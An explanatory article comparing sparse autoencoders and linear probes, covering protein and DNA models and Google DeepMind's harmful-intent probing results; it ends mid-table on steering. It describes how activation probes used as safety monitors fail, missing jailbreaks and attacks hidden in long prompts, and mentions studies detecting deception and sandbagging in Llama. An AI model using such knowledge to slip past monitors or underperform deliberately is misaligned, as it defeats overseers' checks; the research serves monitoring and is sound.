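# Sparse autoencoders in scientific models and in AI safety: why the evidence on their usefulness conflicts

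## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what do the two sets of results say?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a larger one to break the larger network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. It learns those parts without labeled examples. Reports conflict on how useful these parts are. In biology, Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, matched parts of a protein model to as many as 143 known concepts, such as binding sites, and *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes similar findings in a model of DNA. In AI safety, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that SAEs did worse than a plain linear classifier at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

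### Activations and superposition

Each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of the input, such as a word fragment in a language model or an amino acid in a protein model. The length of this list is the layer's number of dimensions. Activations are hard to read because most entries don't track a single concept, meaning a property of the input that people can name. A single neuron, the unit that computes one entry, often responds to several unrelated concepts.

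The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) set out the idea using very small networks. In this picture, each concept has its own direction in the space of possible activations, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by its strength. Just as a plane has room for only two directions at right angles, a space of 320 dimensions has room for only 320. Any further concept has to overlap with others, so measuring one also picks up traces of those others. The overlap causes little error as long as concepts are rare and seldom occur together. The small networks did learn to represent concepts this way, with their directions forming shapes such as triangles and pentagons.

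It is harder to show whether large networks do the same. Simon and Zou found that individual neurons in ESM-2, the protein model they studied, matched only 15 concepts, while their SAE matched 143. They read this as a sign of superposition. The difference is suggestive, but a layer of 320 neurons could represent 143 concepts without any overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, also point out that a neuron can respond to several concepts without superposition. If two neurons represent two concepts, and training happens to rotate the concepts' directions 45 degrees away from the neurons, both neurons respond to both concepts, but the directions still do not overlap. An SAE might help in either case, because it can learn directions whether or not they line up with individual neurons.

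### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder turns an activation x into a longer list z. The entries of z are the latents (many papers call them features), and a latent "fires" when its entry is above zero:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

Here E is a matrix of learned weights, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents:

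x̂ = Dz + c

Each column of D is a direction, and together the columns form the dictionary. The rebuilt activation x̂ is therefore a sum of dictionary directions, each weighted by its latent, plus a constant c. Training adjusts all the weights to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The squared distance between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error. The sum of the latents, multiplied by a constant λ that the researchers choose, is a sparsity penalty. Every active latent adds to this penalty, which pushes most latents to zero. Researchers usually fix the columns of D at length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without using fewer latents, by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns to compensate.

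As a side effect, the penalty makes the surviving latents too small. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem and several repairs in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. The simplest repair is TopK, which drops the penalty, keeps the k largest latents for each activation and sets the others to zero. The SAE in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) expands activations of 2,560 numbers from ESMC, a protein model, into 16,384 latents, of which exactly 64 are active at each amino acid. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) describes an SAE for the DNA model Evo 2 that expands 4,096 numbers into 32,768 latents.

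Nothing in these recipes refers to meaning. Researchers can label a latent a "binding-site latent" only after comparing where it fires with where binding sites are. The pressure for sparsity can even make latents match concepts less cleanly, as Shi and colleagues explain, because using one latent for a combination is sparser than using two for its parts. Suppose an SAE has a latent for French text and then learns another for French legal text. The general latent may now stay at zero on French legal documents, so it looks like a detector of French that misses French legal text. Researchers call this absorption.

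### An example in two dimensions

Take a dictionary of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder (tied weights) and there are no offsets, each latent is the dot product of the input with that latent's direction, with negative results set to zero. The dot product is found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results.

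The input (−1, 1.73) is twice d₂. Its dot products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1, so the code is (0, 2, 0), and the decoder returns 2 × d₂, which is the original input. The result is exact even though three concepts share two dimensions, because only one of them is present.

The input (0.5, 0.87) is d₁ + d₂. The two directions have a dot product of −0.5, so each one lowers the other's reading from 1 to 0.5. The code is therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the decoder returns (0.25, 0.43), which has the same direction as the input but half its length.

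Doubling the output would fix that error, but the same interference can also erase a concept from the code. The input (1.5, 0.87) is 2 × d₁ + d₂, and its dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, which gives the code (1.5, 0, 0). The input (1.5, 0), which contains d₁ alone, has the same code. A classifier on the raw activation can tell these two inputs apart by their second coordinate, but a classifier that receives only the code cannot. If all three concepts are present in equal strength, their directions add up to (0, 0), and no method can distinguish that input from an empty one, as Shi and colleagues note for this same geometry.

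A real SAE usually learns its encoder weights separately from its dictionary and works in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where directions can overlap less. The weakness is milder but still present. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a gap between what a single fast encoder computes and the best sparse code that a slower search could find for each input. In the example, the slower search would recover the 2 and the 1.

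### Linear probes and SAE probes

A linear probe is a weighted sum of the entries of an activation, plus a constant, with the weights fitted to labelled examples. To build one for harmful intent, someone must first collect harmful and harmless requests and label them. An SAE needs only many unlabelled activations, and some of its latents may correspond to things that nobody had thought to label.

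An SAE probe is the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, fitted to the same labels, but it takes SAE latents as input instead of the raw activation. It is often limited to k latents. One way to choose them, which Smith and colleagues tried, is to take those whose average values differ most between positive and negative examples. Neither probe therefore gets an advantage from the labels. The probes differ in the representation they use and in any limit on how many latents the SAE probe may use.

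It is not clear from theory whether the SAE or the raw activation should work better. The example above, in which a concept vanishes, favours the raw activation. Shi and colleagues describe a case that seems to favour the SAE. Two independent concepts share a single dimension, and the activation equals the first minus the second. If each concept is present in one input in a hundred, a reading with a ReLU accounts for about 99% of the variation in each concept's value, while the best purely linear reading accounts for half. However, this advantage applies to recovering the concepts' values. A threshold on the same number detects whether either concept is present just as well as the ReLU does, which may partly explain why linear probes are hard to beat at detection.

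Neither kind of probe shows that the network uses the information the probe reads. Shi and colleagues observe that many properties of the input are linearly readable even in networks with random weights. To show that a network uses a property, researchers have to intervene, for instance by changing a latent while the model runs and measuring the effect on the output.

### How the studies keep score

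The tests on harmful intent measure AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

Studies that match latents to biological annotations tend to use F1. Precision is the share of a latent's firings that fall where the concept is present, recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent fires, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. F1 therefore depends on what counts as an occurrence. Simon and Zou found a latent that fires on two positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain, a region of certain proteins that is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was perfect, but its recall was 0.011 when counted by amino acid. They chose to count recall by domain, which raised recall to 1.0 and F1 from about 0.02 to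 1. This choice is defensible because the latent marked every such domain in the test set, but it matters when comparing F1 scores across papers.

The Matthews correlation coefficient scores a detector using all four possible outcomes: hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 being the level of chance. It suits rare targets such as prophages, the remains of viruses lodged in bacterial DNA, because a detector that never reported one would be right about most of a genome but still score 0. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, uses this coefficient.

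Out-of-distribution (OOD) testing uses test examples that differ in kind from the training examples, and it can be combined with any of these scores. For example, a classifier for harmful requests might be tested on jailbreaks (wordings designed to get past a model's refusals) that were absent from its training set. OOD testing is meant to expose spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in one dataset but have nothing to do with the concept, such as a punctuation habit in one of the sources.

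### What the biological models predict

Biological foundation models are large networks that learn from raw biological data much as language models learn from text, by predicting part of the data from the rest. Protein language models such as ESM-2 predict amino acids hidden at random during training, as *Trainable subnetworks reveal insights into structure knowledge organization in protein language models* explains. Evo 2 processes DNA one letter at a time and, according to the *Evo 2* code repository, trains autoregressively, predicting each letter from those before it. Its training data contain about 9 trillion base pairs.

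Single-cell models learn from measurements of how active each gene is in an individual cell, and they too predict hidden measurements from the rest. Of the two best-known models, Geneformer encodes a cell by ranking its genes by activity, while scGPT, trained on 33 million cells, uses the measured values themselves. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) draws on this difference when it compares SAEs for the two models.

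None of these training tasks explicitly involves binding sites or prophages. If a model's activations represent such concepts, it is presumably because the concepts help with prediction. Unlike most researchers who study language models, biologists also have curated databases such as Swiss-Prot, in which experts have recorded what many parts of many proteins do.

### Three candidate explanations

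At least three differences between the two groups of studies could account for the conflict, and more than one may be at work.

One possible explanation for the conflicting results is the difference in domain. A binding site has a location and a chemical function, but harmful intent, as Smith and colleagues suggest, may be a fuzzy notion that depends on the values of whoever wrote the labels. If domain explains the conflict, SAE probes should be competitive with linear probes on proteins and genomes even when both are given the same labels.

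The two sets of results also involve different kinds of task. Spotting harmful intent is a detection task, where the concept is named in advance and labelled examples are available. Much of the biological work is closer to discovery, the search for concepts or patterns that nobody had specified. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng et al., 2025) recommends SAEs for discovery. If this difference explains the conflicting results, SAEs should also help with discovery in language models, and other methods should beat them at detection in biology.

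Finally, the researchers judged success by different standards. Simon and Zou asked whether latents match known annotations better than single neurons do, while Smith and colleagues asked whether SAEs beat the best simple method on a practical task. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who looked only at research on language, attribute much of the disagreement over SAEs to differences in objectives, baselines and the supervision each method receives. If the different standards explain the conflicting results, a linear probe trained on Swiss-Prot's labels might find binding sites as well as any latent does.

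## What did Google DeepMind find on harmful intent?

The best-known negative result on SAEs came from Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, who had spent much of 2024 working on SAEs and had released Gemma Scope, an open collection of them for the company's Gemma 2 language models. On 26 March 2025, Smith and colleagues published an informal post, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They reported that SAE probes did worse than linear probes on a safety task the team had picked partly because SAEs seemed likely to do well on it.

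### Why the team chose this test

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers cannot check an SAE's dictionary against one. They had mostly judged SAEs by how well the SAEs reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 retrospective, calls that measure hard to interpret. A lower error is better, but nobody could say how low it had to be, or what an SAE with that error would be good for.

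Smith and colleagues therefore wanted a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as hard as telling whether a model is faking good behaviour, SAEs should already make something new possible. They would have been encouraged even by an SAE that only scored close to the baseline, as long as it worked in a clearly different way.

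Google DeepMind chose to test probes on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. The researchers expected the linear probe to do better on data like the training data, since it fits its direction to the labels. On unfamiliar data, they expected a probe using only a few SAE latents to do better. A linear probe has thousands of weights and can pick up many faint spurious correlations, while a probe with only a few latents can pick up fewer. If the latents stood for things like danger or violence, the few that mattered most in training should also matter on unfamiliar data.

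### Prompts, probes and dictionaries

The team used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and read its activations at layer 20, where probes worked most reliably. The harmful training requests came from the HarmBench benchmark, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. The label described what the user wanted, not how the model responded, so a harmful request with a successful jailbreak attached still counted as harmful.

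The team then made the task harder by adding jailbreaks, mostly role-play framings, to some harmful requests. It also placed some requests inside a harmless task, such as counting the words in the text, so that the alarming words remained but the user no longer wanted anything dangerous. A probe that detected only alarming words would misclassify these requests.

The OOD set came from different sources than the training data. It drew on AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, on an internal set of chat data, and on a benchmark of harmless prompts that look toxic. Four of the six jailbreaks appeared in training and two only in the OOD set, and the team tended to keep the stronger ones for the OOD set. It also held out two of the four harmless rewordings for that set. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 OOD examples.

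Each latent has a separate activation for every word fragment, so a probe needs a way to score the whole prompt. Smith and colleagues tried using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, and using only its activation at the marker that ends the user's turn. Using the highest activation worked slightly better. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had seen a larger benefit from that method on biological misuse. Smith and colleagues suspect that Gemma gathers the relevant information at the end of the prompt, which would leave little for the highest-activation method to add.

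The first SAE results were disappointing, and the team wondered whether the SAEs themselves were the problem. The original Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model had been trained on general text formatted as user prompts, not on the model's own replies in conversation. The researchers trained new SAEs on chat data from scratch and also fine-tuned the old ones on it. In some versions they reset a share of the latents before fine-tuning, and in others they added the probes' own prompts to the training data. Every version trained on real chat data beat the original SAEs, and the differences between versions were too small to matter. The researchers used the fine-tuned SAEs for most of the later work because those were the quickest to make.

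### Linear probes won

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the out-of-distribution prompts, with an AUROC of about 0.999. The team had not expected it to do so well.

A probe on the single best latent did much worse and could not fully separate even the training prompts. Fine-tuning raised its score considerably, and in some cases the best fine-tuned latent came close to the linear probe on the OOD set. Probes on 2 to 50 latents did better. According to the post's results section, five latents closed most of the gap, while its summary gives about 20 as the number needed to fit the training set. These probes were close to perfect on new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts. Unlike the linear probe, they did worse on the OOD set, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half of this gap. Choosing latents with a regression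 that penalises using many of them, instead of by the difference in average values, changed little.

In another comparison, the team removed the limit on the number of latents and trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations.

| | Training | Validation | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the linear probe on raw activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | about 0.999 |
| AUROC lost on reconstructions, original SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
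| AUROC lost on reconstructions, fine-tuned SAE | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A loss of 0.048 lowers the OOD score to about 0.95, so the probe misranks about one pair in 20 instead of one in 1,000. A perfect reconstruction would equal the original activation and cause no loss, so this loss must come from the SAE's errors, not from the probe's sparsity. Smith and colleagues take it to mean that the SAE discards information about harmful intent. The information might also survive in a form that leads the probe to learn a direction that transfers badly. Training a probe on reconstructions of the OOD prompts themselves would distinguish these two explanations. Fine-tuning reduced this loss by only about a fifth, much less than it helped the sparse probes. Perhaps it mostly concentrated the concept in fewer latents and did less to preserve it.

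The linear probe scored 0.999, so an SAE probe could tie or lose but had no room to show the advantage the team had predicted. On a test where the linear probe scored 0.8, for example, the SAE probe could have done better or worse.

### The question-mark latent

The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated HarmBench from Alpaca seemed to respond to question marks. All the harmful examples were instructions and only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The two sets also differed in other formatting details, such as whether prompts ended in brackets, and the team evened these out before the final comparison.

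Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have caught the problem with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the prompts by hand. A linear probe's weights would not have pointed to question marks so directly. The latent revealed more about the dataset than about Gemma, so the same method could work for models that have no SAE. A team could check its data with a small open model that has an SAE, then train probes on a larger model.

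This success complicates the main result, because the researchers also trained the linear probe on the cleaned data. The probe could no longer learn the question-mark shortcut, and this presumably helped its OOD score. The researchers acknowledge that this tilts the comparison slightly against SAEs. A comparison of whole workflows would have given the team without SAEs the uncleaned data. The SAE deserves less credit if other tools would also have found the flaw, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found spurious correlations about as well with simpler methods.

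### How well linear probes hold up elsewhere

Later tests make it hard to believe that linear probes have solved the detection of harmful requests, despite the score of 0.999. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the activations of seven models to separate harmful from harmless prompts. Accuracy was above 98% on prompts like those in the classifiers' training data. It fell below 50% for every model on HarmBench and AdvBench, which were new to them, and one classifier for Gemma 3 27B recognised none of the HarmBench prompts.

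The classifiers had learned to recognize phrasing and trigger words. When Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, for example by changing a bomb to bread, the classifiers still classified most of the prompts as harmful. Rewording the same innocent prompts fixed most of these errors. The problem is similar to the one with the question marks, and it arose in data that nobody had cleaned.

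The two studies are less contradictory than they look. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, whereas AUROC measures only how well a classifier ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. A classifier can rank every harmful prompt above the harmless ones and still put them all on the wrong side of its threshold. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that thresholds set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and that the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The DeepMind training set also included jailbreaks and harmless rewordings, which probably forced the probe to learn something closer to intent.

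Google DeepMind found the same fragility in probes it built for a product. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained a plain linear probe on short prompts and averaged its score over all the words. At its chosen threshold, this probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts and 70% of known jailbreaks. A more elaborate probe, which scores short stretches of text and keeps the highest score, missed about 3% and 2%, respectively. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes now deployed in Gemini.

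Smith and colleagues thus seem to have tested the linear probe under favorable conditions, with clean data, short prompts and a score that ignores thresholds. These later tests don't show that SAE probes would do better under harder conditions, because they concern probes on raw activations. An SAE probe also needs a threshold and learns from whatever correlations the training data contain.

### Four explanations

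Smith and colleagues sort what a probe can learn into noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise means quirks of the training examples. It cannot explain the result, because both kinds of probe did almost perfectly on new prompts from the same sources. The SAE probes must have relied more on spurious correlations or captured less of the true signal. The researchers offer four possible reasons.

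The first explanation is that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts. Suppose a flawless dictionary had separate latents for fraud, weapons, stalking and two hundred other kinds of harm. A probe limited to 20 latents would miss many of them, while a linear probe could add them all up. Google DeepMind considers this a possibly fundamental problem, because people want to detect things like harmful intent, and a method that does not isolate them is of limited use even when it works as designed. Alternatively, the concept may be too fuzzy, though it would then be odd that the linear probe worked so well on datasets from other sources.

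The second and third reasons concern the quality of current SAEs. The dictionary may contain the right concepts in a distorted form, for instance because of absorption, or it may lack some of the necessary directions, so that the probe has to approximate them with other latents. Better training could fix either problem. The results give both explanations some support. Fine-tuning on chat data improved the scores, which would be surprising if the concept itself were the whole problem. Probes also performed worse on SAE reconstructions than on the original activations, which shows that the SAEs damage something the probes need.

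Finally, an SAE may represent spurious patterns as clearly as meaningful ones, as with the question-mark latent. Sparsity would then not favor the meaningful latents, so there would be no reason to expect a sparse probe to perform better. This would not be a defect in the SAE, and someone could in principle read the latents and remove the suspicious ones. The team had in effect already done this by cleaning the data, so this explanation requires a spurious pattern that the team missed.

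The DeepMind researchers guess that several of these are true at once. Only the first counts against SAEs as a method, and only if it holds generally for the concepts that safety researchers need, which a study of one concept in one model cannot establish.

### What the team decided

The team stopped prioritizing basic research on SAEs, at least for a while. It planned to study how models change during training, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before they answer. Smith and colleagues call the probing result disheartening but say that it would not have been enough on its own to change their priorities. Other groups had reported SAE failures in probing, steering and making models forget dangerous knowledge, and the successes with proper baselines mostly involved rather contrived tasks. The team argues that if SAEs were a big step forward, good uses should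 not be so hard to find.

The DeepMind researchers still expected SAEs to help with exploratory work, such as debugging strange behaviour in a model. They did not tell others to stop working on SAEs or rule out returning to the subject themselves, but they suspected that the field had invested too much in one tool. They wanted future research to focus less on improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations and more on finding out why SAEs fail at practical tasks.

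Nine months later the lab's position was much the same. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the prediction that sparse SAE probes would generalise better as mostly false, with a partial exception for detecting personal data. It calls SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but recommends building a labelled dataset once there is something specific to study. The same month, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), an open suite of interpretability tools for the Gemma 3 models that includes SAEs. The lab evidently still thought other researchers would find them useful.

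### Would a perfect SAE have won?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected mainly to the interpretation of the result. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team and co-wrote the post, had said that the experiment tested two of the original hopes for SAEs, namely that they would represent concepts crisply and break an activation down completely. Marks replied that it tested neither, because an SAE could do both perfectly and sparse probes on its latents might still generalise no better than a linear probe. Marks thought the team had instead tested the idea that classifiers generalise better when they rely on a small set of sensible concepts. That idea might have been true, but it isn't really about SAEs, and Marks thought the arguments for it were already weak.

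Marks also argued that using a linear probe only to classify prompts, without examining its direction, is not interpretability. On this view, when such a probe beats an SAE, the result should count against interpretability in general for that task, not just against SAEs.

Nanda answered that the probing result was one of several reasons for the change of course, and that the team disagreed about how much weight it deserved. But if the case for SAEs is practical, they have to work on tasks that matter, such as detecting harmful intent. Nanda would have been content with a slightly worse score, but took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs had failed to find the right concept, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model or because the SAEs were bad.

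Marks's reasoning about the sparse probes seems right, since the example with two hundred kinds of harm shows how even a perfect dictionary could lose. But the objection doesn't cover the probes on reconstructions, where a perfect SAE would have lost nothing and the actual ones lost 0.04 to 0.05. Marks accepts that poor reconstruction is a reason to think less of SAEs in particular. Nanda's point about the gap is harder to assess because the post describes it in two ways. In the summary, the OOD performance of the sparse probes is distinctly worse, while in the results section only a small gap generally remains with five or more latents. The gap is plainly large for a single latent, but whether it is small enough at 20 latents to meet Nanda's own standard is a matter of judgement.

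A commenter under the post raised a different concern about fairness, that the linear probe starts with an advantage because an SAE can lose information from the activation but never add any. The SAE may also have learned the model's own notion of harm, which could differ slightly from the labellers'. To test for this, the commenter proposed predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request. The labels would then come from the model's behaviour, so a latent would no longer be penalised for matching the model's notion of harm better than the labellers'.

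Marks said a fair test would let people read what the latents mean and keep or discard them on that basis. The DeepMind researchers selected latents using statistics on the training prompts, and considered meaning only when cleaning the data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) reports a test close to the one Marks proposed, but with principal components instead of SAE latents. Principal components are the directions along which a set of activations varies most, and like SAE latents, they can be found without labels. Yoo and Skapars trained probes to detect deception by Llama 3.1 8B in role-play scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception. A language model described each of the first 100 components and rated how well it was likely to carry over to new settings.

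A probe on the 19 top-rated components raised AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports that conceal insider trading, and from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). When Yoo and Skapars instead picked the components that mattered most to a probe on the training data, which is similar to how the DeepMind team picked its latents, they gained nothing over the ordinary linear probe. So a small set of directions can beat a full linear probe on unfamiliar data if the directions are chosen by meaning and the linear probe leaves room for improvement. The study covers only one model and one training set, and these gains did not require an SAE.

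Marks and some readers of the post also disagreed about labels. Marks expects interpretability to be most valuable where no dataset can isolate the behaviour being studied. For example, a model that reports its own beliefs and a model that reports its user's beliefs will give the same answers whenever those beliefs match. One commenter doubted that such cases would be common if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as they now put into interpretability. The harmful-intent test had thousands of labelled prompts, so it provides no evidence for either side.

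## Do other tests on language models agree?

Other tests mostly agree on detection. The harmful-intent experiment covered only one concept and left almost no room for SAE probes to do better. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe on 113 tasks and looked for conditions in which SAEs might have an advantage. Their study is not fully independent of the DeepMind one, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. Other groups have tested SAEs for steering, with more mixed results.

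### 113 tasks and five baselines

Each task is to answer a yes-or-no question about a text. Some questions depend on facts, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball. Others are harder, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B and recorded the activation at the last word fragment in layer 20, where the baselines had done best. To build an SAE probe, they used 16 or 128 latents of a Gemma Scope SAE. Like the DeepMind team, they chose the latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. They then trained a logistic regression on these latents, which is a linear probe that outputs a probability.

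Dictionary size, from about 16,000 latents to a million, hardly mattered. Probes did better when they could use more latents, and also when more of the SAE's latents could fire at once. So sparsity seems to have reduced accuracy, at least on test data like the training data. The main comparison used the least sparse SAEs, which the researchers had chosen partly by their test scores. This slightly biases the comparison in the SAEs' favour.

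The baselines were five methods applied to the raw activations:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the activations' principal components
- nearest neighbours, which gives a text the label of the most similar training texts
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

### The "quiver of arrows" test

The researchers wanted to know whether someone who already has these five methods would gain anything from having SAE probes as well. They call their test the quiver of arrows, with each method as an arrow. For each task it works as follows:

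1. Train every baseline on the training examples.
2. Score each one on separate validation examples and choose the best.
3. Record the chosen method's AUROC on the test examples.
4. Repeat the first three steps with SAE probes among the candidates.
5. Subtract the first test score from the second.

If no SAE probe scores highest in validation, the difference is zero. Suppose instead that logistic regression scores 0.91 in validation and 0.90 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.88. The user picks the SAE probe and scores 0.02 lower on the test. The comparison rightly counts this loss, because nobody can see the test scores before choosing. Picking the best of many SAE probes by test score would make SAEs look better than they are, since some would score well by luck.

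Each extra candidate also adds a chance that a worse probe will be selected because of a lucky validation score, so adding several SAE probes can itself lower test performance. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also compared average test scores without the quiver, and the baselines still scored higher.

With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe scored highest in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks. Average test performance fell slightly when SAE probes were added to the options. The researchers had expected no gain with this much data. Their results with Llama 3.1 8B were similar, though SAE probes did help on a few tasks.

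### Four harder conditions

There was more reason to expect SAE probes to help where a linear probe might perform poorly, such as when labelled examples are scarce. A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights, too many to determine from 20 labelled examples. If a few SAE latents already represent the right concepts, a probe restricted to those latents should need fewer examples. Labelled data is often scarce for proteins too, and researchers have run a similar comparison there.

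| Condition | What the researchers varied | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | Logistic regression against one SAE probe |
| Shifted test data | Eight tasks with altered test texts | Logistic regression against one SAE probe |

The quiver needs validation data that resemble the test data. They don't when labels are noisy or texts are shifted, so the researchers compared individual probes in those tests.

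SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of the four conditions. With very few labels, they often ranked first in validation, but mainly because several methods scored perfectly on a handful of examples and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAEs. On shifted data, where the DeepMind team had also hoped for an advantage, logistic regression generally did better.

One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room", with English training texts and French test texts. The best latent, whose automatically written description mentioned living rooms and parlours, was almost perfect in English, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 in French. When the researchers gave it the phrase in different languages, it responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. The latent evidently tracked English wording more than the idea of a living room, and its description did not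 reveal this.

The researchers also ran a test close to the one Marks proposed. For three tasks, they asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were and to mark down any that looked spurious. Keeping only the most relevant latents raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, much less than the losses from the shift, and failed on the third. In the living-room task, o1 ranked a latent for laboratory equipment last, yet that latent scored best in French. Three tasks are too few to settle Marks's point, but the results suggest that removing spurious latents is not enough when the relevant ones transfer badly.

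SAEs looked more useful for checking data. In CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent flagged sentences such as "An example of these substances be tobacco", which CoLA labels as grammatical. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from CoLA's label on a quarter of them. The latent matched the vote on those sentences more often than logistic regression did. The two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse where the labels were right.

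Logistic regression also revealed mislabelled sentences when the researchers checked where its most confident predictions contradicted the labels. But in a forum post about the study, Kantamneni and Engels say that the SAE made such problems considerably easier to find, because descriptions of its latents were already available online. They also expect their baseline to miss spurious patterns that are only the second or third most important in a dataset.

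### Attention-pooled baselines

All these probes used only the last word fragment. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value in the prompt (max-pooling). A latent's highest value shows whether its concept appeared anywhere in the prompt. But they also max-pooled the raw activations for their baseline, which makes much less sense because single entries rarely track a concept, and the highest values of different entries may come from different words. Kantamneni and colleagues found that raw activations pooled in this way work poorly.

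They built a stronger baseline that learns which parts of the prompt to use. If xₜ is the activation at word fragment t, the probe's score is

score = a₁(x₁ · v) + a₂(x₂ · v) + … + aₙ(xₙ · v)

where

aₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / [exp(x₁ · q) + … + exp(xₙ · q)]

The direction v acts as an ordinary linear probe. The direction q sets how much each word fragment counts, using positive weights that add up to one. Training fits both directions to the labels.

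Last-fragment SAE probes beat baselines that used only the last word fragment on 2.2% of tasks, and max-pooled SAE probes beat them on 19.6%. When the researchers used validation scores to choose between pooled and last-fragment probes for both methods, with attention pooling available to the baselines, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. The text gives the sample as 60 tasks, but the full results list 46, and the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The apparent advantage of max-pooled SAE probes therefore rested on a few tasks, and about half of it disappeared when the baselines could also use pooling.

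This helps explain why some classification papers favour SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that SAE classifiers beat classifiers trained on the model's activations. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the baseline in that paper used only the last word fragment, while the SAE classifiers could pool over the whole text. A pooled SAE classifier can beat that baseline and still lose to a linear probe that also pools, so the positive and negative results can both be correct.

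Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against treating pooling as the whole explanation, because both studies tried it. The studies also differed in which latents they used and how they processed them. For example, Gallifant and colleagues used every latent and reduced each to on or off, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues found that this reduction made their probes worse. To find out which difference matters, someone would have to hold the model, layer, data, labels and tuning effort fixed and vary one choice at a time.

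### Steering

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) report the best-known negative result on steering. They took 500 concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents and tried to make Gemma 2 models include each concept in answers to unrelated instructions. To steer with an SAE, they added a multiple of the latent's dictionary direction to the activations.

A language model gave every answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detected the same concepts in text.

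| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent that the description belongs to | 0.695 | 0.165 |
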